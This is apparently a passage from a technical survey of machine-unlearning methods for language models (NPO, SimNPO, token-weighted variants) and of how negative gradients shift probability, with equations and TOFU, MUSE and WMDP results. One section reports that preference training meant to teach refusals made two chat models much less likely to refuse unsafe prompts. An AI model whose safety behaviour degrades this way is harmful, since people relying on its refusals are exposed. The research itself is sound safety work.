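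They then enlarged the forget set beyond TOFU's standard sizes. NPO with a retain term was again the only method to pass at 20% and 30%. At 50%, or 100 authors, its forget quality was only about $10^{-3}$ with the default settings. With the retain term weighted five times as heavily, it passed 0.05 with a model utility above 0.55, and a weight of twelve did the same for 90%. They scored these larger tasks on the questions from the standard 10% forget set, as a proxy for the full forget set.

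Besides protecting utility, the retain term improved forget quality on the 10% task when its weight was raised from 0 to 2, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. Forget quality fell again when the weight was raised from 2 to 5. They conjecture that the retain term preserves answer templates and sentence structure while the NPO term removes the facts, so that the model gives wrong names in appropriately structured sentences, as a retrained model would. If they are right, the retain term was doing part of the credit assignment that NPO does not do. TOFU is unusually favourable to this because the biographies of retained and forgotten authors share a format.

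### How the tokens share the weight

The logarithm of $r$ is a sum over tokens, and so is the gradient that $W$ multiplies:

$$\log r=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})},\qquad W\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}W\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}).$$

Every token contributes to $r$, and every token then gets the same $W$. A few cases show what this does.

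| Change since unlearning began | $r$ | $W$ at $\beta=1$ | $W$ at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, each 10% less likely | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 200 tokens, each 10% less likely | $7\times10^{-10}$ | about $10^{-9}$ | 0.22 |
| 20 tokens: one name 1,000 times less likely, the other 19 unchanged | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| 20 tokens: the name unchanged, the other 19 each 30% less likely | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.67 |

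In the first row, $r$ is $0.9^{20}$, or 0.12. Losing a tenth of each token's probability is hardly forgetting, since a token that started at 0.9 is now at 0.81 and is still the model's first choice. Yet the penalty's weight has already fallen by nearly four fifths at $\beta=1$, though by only a tenth at $\beta=0.1$. With 200 tokens, the weight at $\beta=0.1$ also falls to 0.22, so for the same $\beta$, the penalty on a long answer weakens after a much smaller change per token.

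The third and fourth rows show opposite unlearning results. In the third, the model can no longer produce the name, and its English is intact. In the fourth, the model can still produce the name, and all the damage is to the ordinary words around it. NPO gives both answers almost the same weight because their total probability has fallen by about the same factor.

No value of $\beta$ can end the penalty on one word while continuing it on another. If the name was the only secret, it is ideal that the penalty stops in the third row at $\beta=1$, because the other 19 tokens are not damaged further. But the TOFU answer about Hina Ameen names two universities and three degrees, and at $\beta=1$ the penalty on "Cambridge" has also practically ended once "Karachi" is a thousand times less likely. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty continues at two thirds of its strength on "Cambridge", but also on "Karachi"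 and on every "of" and "the".

The shared weight $W$ also keeps the relative pushes on an answer's tokens the same as in gradient ascent. Suppose the probability of "Karachi" has fallen from 0.9 to 0.0009, while "Cambridge" is still at 0.9. Gradient ascent pushes each token by $1-p$, so NPO pushes "Karachi" by almost exactly $W$ and "Cambridge" by $0.1W$. The word that is already unlikely gets about ten times the push of the one that is still likely. Unlikelihood training, whose push is $p$, would push harder on "Cambridge". NPO applies saturation weighting to the answer as a whole but not to individual tokens.

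In real training, the tokens' probabilities don't change independently, and the weight $W$ falls early. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tracked it on TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B and found that the average fell quickly from 1 to 0 in a run of about 60 updates. They also estimated how much an update on each forget example would help forgetting and how much it would hurt the rest of the model. NPO tended to give larger weights to examples whose updates did little harm, which helps explain why it preserves utility. But these examples often contributed little to forgetting, and some that would have been both harmless and useful got small weights. Wang and colleagues then gave each token its own version of $W$, and a few months later other researchers restricted NPO to selected words.

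### Length, memorisation and the reference model

The first major revision of NPO in 2024 kept the shared weight and focused on the reference model. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that dividing by the reference model's probability puts the penalty on the wrong answers, a fault they call reference model bias. NPO lowers each answer's probability relative to its starting value, however close the answer already was to being forgotten. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the size of the update can vary with an answer's length and original likelihood.

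Fan and colleagues illustrate the effect of length with a simplified equation. Let $a$ be the average log-probability per token, measured from its starting point, and treat it as the one quantity that training changes. An answer of $|y|$ tokens has $|y|$ terms in its gradient, so

$$\frac{da}{dt}\approx-2|y|\,e^{\beta|y|a},\qquad a(t)=-\frac{1}{\beta|y|}\log\big(1+2\beta|y|^2t\big).$$

The time needed to halve the typical token's probability is then $(2^{\beta|y|}-1)/(2\beta|y|^2)$. When $\beta|y|$ is small, this is close to $0.35/|y|$, so an answer twice as long takes half the time. Fan and colleagues conclude that NPO unlearns long answers faster than short ones.

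But this conclusion holds only while $\beta|y|$ is small. At $\beta=0.1$, the same formula gives a time of about 0.04 for 20 tokens and 131 for 200, because the weight on the long answer is almost zero well before its typical token has lost half its probability. A longer answer therefore gets a stronger initial push, but the push ends sooner.

They split TOFU's 5% forget set by answer length, and NPO reached a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. Both numbers are p-values far above 0.05, so the test detects no difference from the retrained model in either half, and the gap between the two scores means little. A controlled experiment is more persuasive. They trained a small model on sequences drawn from ten symbols, with two groups to forget, one of length 20 and one of length 5. NPO damaged the retained sequences more than the new method did when each had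 forgotten the short sequences as well as a retrained model. Every symbol in these sequences is equally informative, so this effect comes purely from length, not from differences between tokens such as names and articles.

The strongest result comes from an experiment in which Fan and colleagues split a forget set into two random halves, trained the original model on only one, and then tried to unlearn both. NPO's forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorised, where unlearning matters. NPO initially gives every answer a weight of about 1, whether or not the model knows it, so part of the training goes into suppressing answers the model could not have given.

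### SimNPO

Deleting the reference model from NPO's weight leaves $2p_\theta^\beta/p_\theta^\beta$, which is a constant, so the method becomes gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues turned instead to simple preference optimization (SimPO), a variant of DPO from earlier in 2024. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. This saves the memory needed for a second model and matches the quantity that matters when a model generates text.

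SimNPO takes over this score. Write $\bar p=p_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$ for the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. In the default version the loss and its gradient weight are

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+\bar p^{\,\beta}\big)\Big],\qquad W'=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}.$$

The full version has a margin $\gamma$ that keeps the penalty active for longer, but setting it to zero gave the best balance of forgetting and utility. Dividing by $|y|$ turns the sum of token gradients into an average, so a long answer no longer starts with a larger gradient. Because $\bar p$ is the model's current confidence and not a ratio, the weight differs between answers from the first step. At $\beta=2.5$, before dividing by length, a memorised answer with $\bar p=0.99$ has a weight of 0.99 and an unfamiliar one with $\bar p=0.3$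 has a weight of 0.09. In the experiment with two halves, SimNPO scored 0.70 on both, with a model utility of 0.57 compared with NPO's 0.49.

As $\beta$ goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent divided by answer length. Fan and colleagues also tested this version, with a retain term, and it produced much better forgetting than gradient ascent without the division. Some of the gain therefore comes from the division alone.

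On the standard benchmarks they report a consistent but mostly modest advantage for SimNPO.

| Benchmark and measure | Original | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 5%, forget quality | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU 5%, model utility | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| TOFU 10%, forget quality | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| TOFU 10%, model utility | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| MUSE news, knowledge of forget set | 62.9 | 56.9 | 44.8 |
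| MUSE news, knowledge of retain set | 54.3 | 37.6 | 39.7 |
| MUSE books, knowledge of retain set | 67.0 | 23.7 | 48.3 |
| WMDP, biosecurity accuracy | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MMLU accuracy after WMDP unlearning | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The gain in utility is largest on the Harry Potter books. On WMDP, NPO and SimNPO both brought accuracy on dangerous biology close to the 25% expected from guessing, but they also lost much of the model's general knowledge. RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of hazardous text, only reduced biology accuracy to 32% but kept MMLU accuracy at 57%. Fan and colleagues call this loss of utility a limitation of both NPO and SimNPO, since both still work by driving the model away from its original state.

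They also tried to undo the unlearning by briefly retraining each model on a fifth of the TOFU forget set. Forget quality fell more slowly for SimNPO than for NPO. NPO's unlearning was less robust when the retraining used the shortest answers than random ones, which fits the diagnosis that NPO does not unlearn short answers enough.

Other groups have not found SimNPO consistently better than NPO. Yang and colleagues compared the two on TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, where the original model has an extraction strength of 0.85 on both the retain and forget sets. SimNPO kept more of the retain set (0.68 against 0.58) but also more of the forget set (0.20 against 0.11). On the 10% task it did worse than NPO on both sets. They also measured higher forget quality for NPO on the 5% task (0.05 against 0.0001), whereas Fan and colleagues found SimNPO higher. On WMDP, NPO barely forgot, with a biosecurity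 accuracy of 0.53, while SimNPO reached 0.35 but lost far more general knowledge (0.34 on MMLU against 0.56). Much of the difference between the methods probably depends on tuning, which determines how much utility each one trades for forgetting. *Unlearning That Lasts* reports severe losses of utility with SimNPO even with a retain term, and attributes them to the missing reference model, without which nothing in the forget loss limits how far the model moves from the original.

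SimNPO doesn't change how the penalty is divided among the tokens of an answer. If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and $\beta=2.5$, the weight is 0.87, again leaving out the division by length. If one of those tokens, a name, becomes a thousand times less likely, $\bar p$ falls only from 0.90 to 0.64, and the weight only to 0.49. NPO at $\beta=1$ would have stopped penalising all 20 tokens by then, whereas SimNPO still penalises all of them, including the forgotten name, at more than half its initial strength. In an answer of 200 tokens, the same drop in the name's probability would lower the weight only from 0.87 to 0.83. Averaging makes the weight less sensitive to any single word, even though that word may be the only information in a long answer that needs to be unlearned.

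*CALIBURN* (2026) lists this as a limitation of both methods, because a weight on the entire sequence cannot adjust the penalty token by token. The sample answers that Fan and colleagues print show the kind of damage one would expect. When asked about the professions of Hina Ameen's parents, both models gave the same fluent but wrong answer, a research scientist and a counselor, and the NPO model then added a sentence beginning with a stray German word. When asked about another author's writing style, both models repeated the word "running".

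## Where the probability goes when a response is penalised, 2024 to 2025

Penalising one answer also changes the probability of other text, through both the softmax and the weights that all sentences share. In 2024 two research groups studied these side effects in DPO, from which NPO derives, and later experiments found similar effects in unlearning.

### One step on four words

Suppose a model with a four-word vocabulary must choose the word after "University of". The table shows one gradient ascent step against "Karachi" from two starting points. The step raises every other word's logit in proportion to that word's probability. The step size, $\eta=1$, is large enough to make the effect visible.

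| Word | "Karachi" likely: before | After | "Karachi" unlikely: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi (penalised) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Lahore | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Oxford | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Cambridge | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

When "Karachi" starts at a probability of 0.50, it loses 0.199 and "Lahore" gains 0.193, which is 97% of the freed probability. A split in proportion to the alternatives' probabilities would have given "Lahore" only 80%. When "Karachi" starts at 0.02, it loses only 0.016, but "Lahore" still gains 0.106, nearly seven times as much. Most of that gain comes from "Oxford" and "Cambridge", neither of which was penalised.

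A short calculation gives the condition for an alternative to gain. For a small step, the log-probability of alternative $v$ changes by

$$\Delta\log p_v\approx\eta\,(p_v-c),\qquad c=\sum_{j\neq t}p_j^2-p_t(1-p_t),$$

so $v$ gains if its probability is above $c$ and loses if it is below. The likeliest alternative always gains, because the sum of squares is at most its probability times $1-p_t$. If the penalised token has at least half the probability, $c$ is zero or negative and every alternative gains. With "Karachi" at 0.02, $c$ is 0.52, and only "Lahore" is above it.

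### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this flow of probability towards the most likely alternative the squeezing effect. They proved that when only the last layer of a classifier changes, a gradient ascent step always lowers the probability of the penalised label and raises that of the most likely other label. The effect on the remaining labels depends on the starting distribution. In a simulation with 50 roughly equally likely labels, the freed probability spread evenly. When one label already has most of the probability, nearly all the others lose probability.

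The effect is strongest when the distribution is peaked and the penalised token is already unlikely. Both conditions are common in DPO. A pretrained model usually concentrates its probability on a few next tokens, and the rejected answers often come from people or other models, so the model in training may assign them low probability.

Ren and Sutherland used this to explain why several groups had seen DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, when it should raise the first and lower the second. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the probability of the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rewordings of each. All of these eventually became less likely, and the probability moved to the tokens that the model ranked first at each position. The average log-probability of the sequence formed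 by these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data, a larger rise than ordinary training had given the preferred answers (−130 to −90).

The top-ranked tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that models repeat phrases after long preference training because the distribution becomes increasingly peaked. This peaked distribution could also contribute to the repetition in unlearned models, though they didn't test this.

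To weaken the squeezing, they trained the model to produce both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable when the penalty began. This worked, and it also improved the model's answers as judged by ChatGPT and Claude. Before DPO, both judges slightly favoured the model trained the usual way. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the model with the extra training in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%.

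Squeezing is weaker at the start of unlearning, because a memorised token is still likely. It is strongest once the token has become improbable, which is also when gradient ascent pushes hardest. Saturation weighting should therefore limit squeezing as well as the collapse it was designed to prevent.

Negative gradients don't always make a model's output narrower. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematical reasoning only to avoid their own wrong answers. The models' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread probability, stayed close to its original level, whereas training only on correct answers reduced it quickly. The models also became more likely to find a correct answer, whether they had one attempt or 256. The penalised answers tended to be likely because the models had sampled them.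 The loss also lowered each token's probability rather than its logarithm, which multiplies the gradient by $p_t$ and so shrinks it for unlikely tokens.

Later papers mostly accept the squeezing effect and extend it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the simulations, and *SPS* (2026) applies the argument to whole sequences. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the effect to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

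### Preferred answers that lose probability

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for when training lowers the DPO loss but makes the preferred answers less likely on average. This can happen because the loss depends only on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer becomes ten times less likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the loss still falls.

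Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, which earlier researchers attributed to long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to other spellings such as "yes". They call a shift to equivalent answers benign and a shift to much worse ones catastrophic.

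The explanation lies in how a model computes its logits. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden representation $h$, and it has an output vector $W_v$ for every token $v$. The logit of $v$ is the inner product $W_v\cdot h$. The softmax's log-sum cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so

$$\log p_{\text{No}}-\log p_{\text{Never}}=(W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}})\cdot h.$$

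Training widens this gap by moving $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$. Every token's logit then changes in proportion to the inner product of its vector with that difference.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for how negative a word is and one for how mild. Let "No" be $(2,1)$, "Never" $(3,0)$ and "Yes" $(-2,1)$. The difference between "No" and "Never" is $(-1,1)$, so a step of size 1 changes the logit of "No" by −1, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +3. "No" is now further ahead of "Never", but "Yes" has gained the most. The two words to be separated are both negative, so subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that points away from negative words. (Training also adjusts the output vectors themselves, which helps "No", so displacement occurs only when the shift in $h$ outweighs this.)

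Longer answers have a hidden representation at every position. If the preferred and rejected answers produce similar representations, the penalty on one carries over to the other. Razin and colleagues measure this with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Write $H^+$ for the sum of the representations over the preferred answer and $H^-$ for the sum over the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^--\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

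A higher CHES score predicts more displacement. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, ranking the groups by CHES matched ranking them by displacement exactly. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. Comparing the words therefore isn't enough, and similarity has to be measured inside the model.

#### The refusal experiment and the data filter

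The most worrying result came from safety training, where DPO made two chat models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. Razin and colleagues had each model write two answers to each prompt, used a judge model to label the refusals, and then trained the models to prefer refusals. But the models were already fairly safe, and for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. As with "No" and "Never", penalising one refusal made the opposite response more likely.

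One proposed remedy is to filter the data. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary training term on the preferred answers also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but keeping more brought the problem back.

Discarding at least 85% of a dataset is a large loss, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that similar pairs may still contain useful information. The paper also shows that displacement was still a problem in 2026. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves models in general use, so much of the displacement there may be harmless.

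Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of the problem in reinforcement learning. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, they studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and rewards those that beat the group's average. For some questions, one update barely raised the probability of the correct answers or even lowered it. In the examples they inspected, the wrong answers were nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of such an answer equally, including the correct steps. These results show that sampling answers from the model itself is not enough to avoid the problem.

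*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) connects the research on squeezing with the research on displacement. In its analysis, penalising a wrong answer does more harm to correct answers when the wrong answer is improbable, as in squeezing, and when its representations resemble those of the correct answer, as in displacement.

### Paraphrases that survive unlearning

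Squeezing matters for unlearning because the most likely alternative to a memorised answer may be the same fact in other words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, looked for this on TOFU's 10% task with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One forget-set answer, about an invented author, was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". NPO cut the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word-overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the unlearned model still replied, "She mainly writes in English."

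That example is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that had never read about the author might well guess English. More convincing is the broader comparison, in which a language model judge rated NPO's answers as closer in meaning to the originals than the answers of a model retrained without the forget set were. Li and colleagues also sampled alternative answers from the original model and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most likely alternatives more probable. This effect persisted under NPO but ended under gradient ascent when the model collapsed.

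Their remedy also penalises the alternatives, either the model's likeliest tokens at each position or whole answers sampled from it. Penalising whole answers raised the combined score for forgetting and utility on this task from NPO's 0.58 to 0.61, compared with 0.64 for the retrained model. On an eight-billion-parameter model, the score rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. The token version penalises alternatives at every position, so at a structural word like "of" it also penalises other words that would have been good English there.

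### Following the penalty through a whole training run

Ren and Sutherland's proofs cover a single training step that uses only a negative gradient. Real training takes many steps and often combines penalties with rewards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, therefore developed endpoint probing, which tests whether a penalty keeps moving the model in a consistent direction.

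They first let training finish and record the final model's answers to a set of prompts. These answers are the endpoints. Then they return to saved copies of the model from earlier in the run. For each copy with weights $\theta_t$, they compute the gradient of the training loss $L$ and the gradient of $L_{\text{end}}$, the ordinary prediction loss on the endpoints. The score is their inner product,

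$$\delta=\nabla L_{\text{end}}(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

A small training step makes the final answers more likely if $\delta$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Gradients are additive, so if a loss has a rewarding part and a penalising part, each can be scored separately. In a check on two training methods, the scores matched the actual effect of single steps almost perfectly.

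Wang and colleagues studied negative-only training by running NPO without a retain term on TOFU's 5% task, using 1B and 3B Llama-3.2 models. They probed the models every ten updates over a 70-update run, and the scores were positive throughout. Although NPO specifies only what to avoid, its updates kept moving the models towards the same replacement answers. This fits the squeezing account, in which the model's existing preferences determine the replacement.

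The scores had to be positive on balance because the penalty was the only training signal and so must have produced the final answers. The informative result is that no score was negative at any probed point. In the larger model, the angle between the two gradients approached 90 degrees as training went on, so the direction became less consistent. The scores measure only whether updates lead to the final answers, not whether those answers are good.

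When training combined penalties with rewards, the results were different:

- In DPO on Pythia-2.8B, the rewarding part drove the model towards its final answers on familiar kinds of prompts, and the penalty had no clear effect of this sort. On prompts from another dataset, the penalty first worked against the final answers and later drove the model towards them. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar switch.
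- In GRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, the penalty consistently worked against the final answers. Wang and colleagues think that it keeps the model exploring alternatives. The GRPO tests covered Gemma and Qwen models on tool use and mathematics.

Working against the final answers isn't necessarily harmful, since removing either part of DPO while its score was negative made the model's answers worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the one-step squeezing account is incomplete for these combined losses. Their criticism may also apply to ordinary unlearning, which usually adds a retain term to the penalty. They did not probe NPO with a retain term, so whether the term changes the direction of the penalty remains open.

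### Direct and indirect damage

These findings suggest that unlearning can harm ordinary language in two ways. Penalising the structural tokens in the forget set, such as the "of" in "University of Karachi", does direct damage. Penalising "Karachi" itself does indirect damage by changing other predictions through the softmax and the shared weights.

Direct damage can start slowly, because gradient ascent lowers a token's probability only slightly while the model is confident in it. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), on reinforcement learning for reasoning, warns that even small penalties on such tokens may harm a model's language without correcting its error. Token weights can prevent this damage. A weight of zero on "of" removes the penalty at that position and its effects elsewhere. Dropping all penalties would go too far, at least in reinforcement learning, where Deng and colleagues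 found that it lowered average performance by 1.3%. They instead weakened the penalty on selected tokens.

The simplest case of indirect damage is a model in which only the output vectors change. Penalise token $t$ at a position with representation $h$, and consider another position, perhaps in another text, with representation $h'$. The logits there change by

$$\Delta z'_t=-\eta\,(1-p_t)\,h\cdot h',\qquad \Delta z'_v=\eta\,p_v\,h\cdot h'\quad\text{for every }v\neq t,$$

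where the probabilities are those at the penalised position. These are the changes from the four-word example, scaled by the similarity of the two positions. If a retained author also studied in Karachi, the model becomes less likely to say so. Ren and Sutherland's general formula has the same structure, with a similarity measure that covers all the model's weights.

Razin and colleagues found that more than 99% of the inner products between representations from different answers were positive in Llama-3-8B, so some similarity is almost unavoidable. How strongly an update on one answer affects others still varies. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single DPO step on one pair also raised the probability of lightly edited versions of the preferred answer but had a negligible effect on unrelated answers. Indirect damage from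 unlearning should therefore be greatest in text that resembles the forget set, such as the biographies of other authors.

In this simplified model, a penalty on "Karachi" mainly changes the logits of place names. It hardly changes the logit of "of" anywhere, because "of" has a probability $p_v$ close to zero right after "University of". In a real model, the penalty also changes the layers that compute the representations, so it can affect unrelated words too.

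Token weights reduce indirect damage by reducing the number of penalised tokens, but they can't eliminate it, because the forget-specific tokens still need a penalty. The clearest evidence of this limit comes from Razin and colleagues' experiments with one-word answers. The whole rejected answer was "Never", which left no structural tokens to exempt from the penalty, and penalising it still helped make "Yes" more likely.

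## Weights from the model's own confidence, early 2025

NPO gives every token of an answer the same weight. In February 2025, Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave each token its own weight, computed only from the probability the model assigns to that token. In May, Yang and colleagues, from the same research group at Hong Kong Baptist University, compared such weights with hand-made labels of the important words.

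### The gradient effect

Scores taken after unlearning show how much a method forgot and damaged, but not when or why. Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore defined the gradient effect (G-effect), which estimates what each training step does to the model's performance. Write $L$ for the unlearning loss and $\ell$ for the ordinary prediction loss on some set of examples. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the model's weights by $-\eta\nabla L$, so it changes $\ell$ by about

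$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla L.$$

The G-effect is the inner product $\nabla\ell\cdot\nabla L$. If it is negative, the step makes the model worse at predicting those examples. A good unlearning loss has a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a G-effect of zero or more on the retain set. (Endpoint probing later used the same inner product, with the model's final answers as the examples.)

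For gradient ascent, $\nabla L$ is $-\nabla\ell_{\text{forget}}$. Its G-effect on the forget set is $-\lVert\nabla\ell_{\text{forget}}\rVert^2$, which is never positive, and its G-effect on the retain set is $-\nabla\ell_{\text{retain}}\cdot\nabla\ell_{\text{forget}}$. Gradient ascent therefore harms performance on the retain set whenever ordinary training on the two sets would move the model in similar directions, which is likely when both sets are biographies written in the same style.

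Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured the G-effect on TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, over about 60 updates. Under gradient ascent, it reached about −350,000 on the forget set, with damage of similar or greater size on the retain set. Most of the forgetting and damage occurred between updates 20 and 40. In the first 20 updates, the forgetting could still outweigh the damage. The effects were largest in the model's first 11 layers, which the researchers take to hold general knowledge.

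NPO's G-effects at $\beta=1$ were thousands of times smaller. NPO is gradient ascent with a weight on each answer, so its G-effect is a weighted sum of the answers' effects under gradient ascent. This breakdown led to the finding that NPO favours answers whose unlearning does little harm but often achieves little. NPO also weighted some answers wrongly. At $\beta=1$, it gave weights between 0.4 and 0.6 to some answers whose unlearning did a lot of harm, and such errors were more common early in training.

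Wang, Zhou and colleagues concluded that the weighting formula was useful but too coarse, and that it would work better on single tokens.

### WGA, TNPO and WTNPO

Their first method starts from gradient ascent. By the chain rule, $\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, so the gradient step that lowers a log-probability is the step that lowers the probability, scaled by $1/p$. They call this factor the inverse confidence and blame it for the collapse. In their gradient ascent run, it passed $10^{17}$ around update 30.

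The problem is smaller than that number suggests. The gradient of $p$ with respect to the token's own logit is $p(1-p)$, and its factor of $p$ cancels the $1/p$. The resulting gradient on the logit has magnitude $1-p$, which never exceeds 1.

Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) multiplies each token's term by a power of its current probability:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}p_k^{\alpha}\,\log p_k,\qquad p_k=p_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k}).$$

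If the weight $p^\alpha$ is treated as a constant, each update lowers the token's logit in proportion to $p^\alpha(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Setting $\alpha=0$ recovers gradient ascent. Setting $\alpha=1$ cancels the factor $1/p$ in the gradient of $\log p$, so the method minimises $p$ rather than $\log p$, as in the later work on penalising wrong answers in mathematics.

| Probability of the token | Push under gradient ascent | WGA, $\alpha=1$ | WGA, $\alpha=5$ |
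|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0095 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.000009 |

The three columns barely differ at a probability of 0.99. At 0.1, gradient ascent is close to its maximum strength, while WGA with $\alpha=5$ has practically stopped. Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe this as a form of early stopping applied to one token at a time.

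Token-wise NPO (TNPO) instead applies NPO's weight to every token. Let $p_{k,\text{ref}}$ be the token's probability under the reference model. Then

$$w_k^{\text{TNPO}}=\frac{2p_k^{\beta}}{p_k^{\beta}+p_{k,\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

WGA's weight depends on the token's current probability, and TNPO's on how far that probability has fallen since unlearning began. At the first step, a token with probability 0.3 has a weight of 0.002 under WGA with $\alpha=5$, but 1 under TNPO. The two weights are similar for memorised text, where nearly every token starts with a probability close to 1.

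Take again the answer of 20 tokens, one of which is a name, and set $\beta=1$.

| Change since unlearning began | NPO, all tokens | TNPO, name | TNPO, each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name 1,000 times less likely, others unchanged | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Name unchanged, others 30% less likely | 0.002 | 1 | 0.82 |

TNPO penalises the name only until the model has forgotten it, which fixes the fault in NPO that matters most when an answer contains several facts. But in the first row, TNPO keeps penalising 19 tokens at full weight, and all of them may be ordinary English. TNPO prevents the model from over-forgetting each token, but it still penalises the structural ones.

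WGA has the same limit because its weight depends only on the token's probability. If "of" and "Karachi" both have a probability of 0.99, they get the same weight. Saturation weighting determines when to stop lowering a token's probability, but not whether to lower it in the first place.

The choice of $\beta$ changes TNPO's strength enormously. The G-effect on the forget set reached the tens of thousands at $\beta=0.1$, the hundreds at $\beta=1$ and only the tens at $\beta=2$. At 0.1, late in the run, damage to the retain set also grew. The reason is visible in the formula, since a name that is 1,000 times less likely still has a weight of 0.67 at $\beta=0.1$. Weighted TNPO (WTNPO) therefore multiplies TNPO's weight by WGA's:

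$$w_k^{\text{WTNPO}}=p_k^{\alpha}\,w_k^{\text{TNPO}}.$$

If the name's probability has fallen from almost 1 to 0.001, $\alpha=0.5$ cuts its weight from 0.67 to 0.02, but it also weakens unlearning.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also coloured the tokens of several answers by weight to see which ones the methods favoured. In an answer about an invented author who had won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize", the fragments "ill" and "Ir" got small weights, while "his", later in the sentence, got a relatively large one. They found this hard to interpret and left open whether it was a flaw. Every TNPO weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token's probability drops, so the model had probably begun to forget the fragments with small weights.

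### Results on TOFU

The main comparison adds a KL retain term to every method, because every forget loss harmed the retain set when used alone. These are the results on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B. The last column gives the natural logarithm of forget quality.

| Method | ES, retain set | ES, forget set | Model utility | Log forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | −32.1 |
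| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −12.4 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | −10.0 |
| TNPO | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 | −32.1 |
| WTNPO | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.64 | −21.4 |
| WGA | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | −16.3 |

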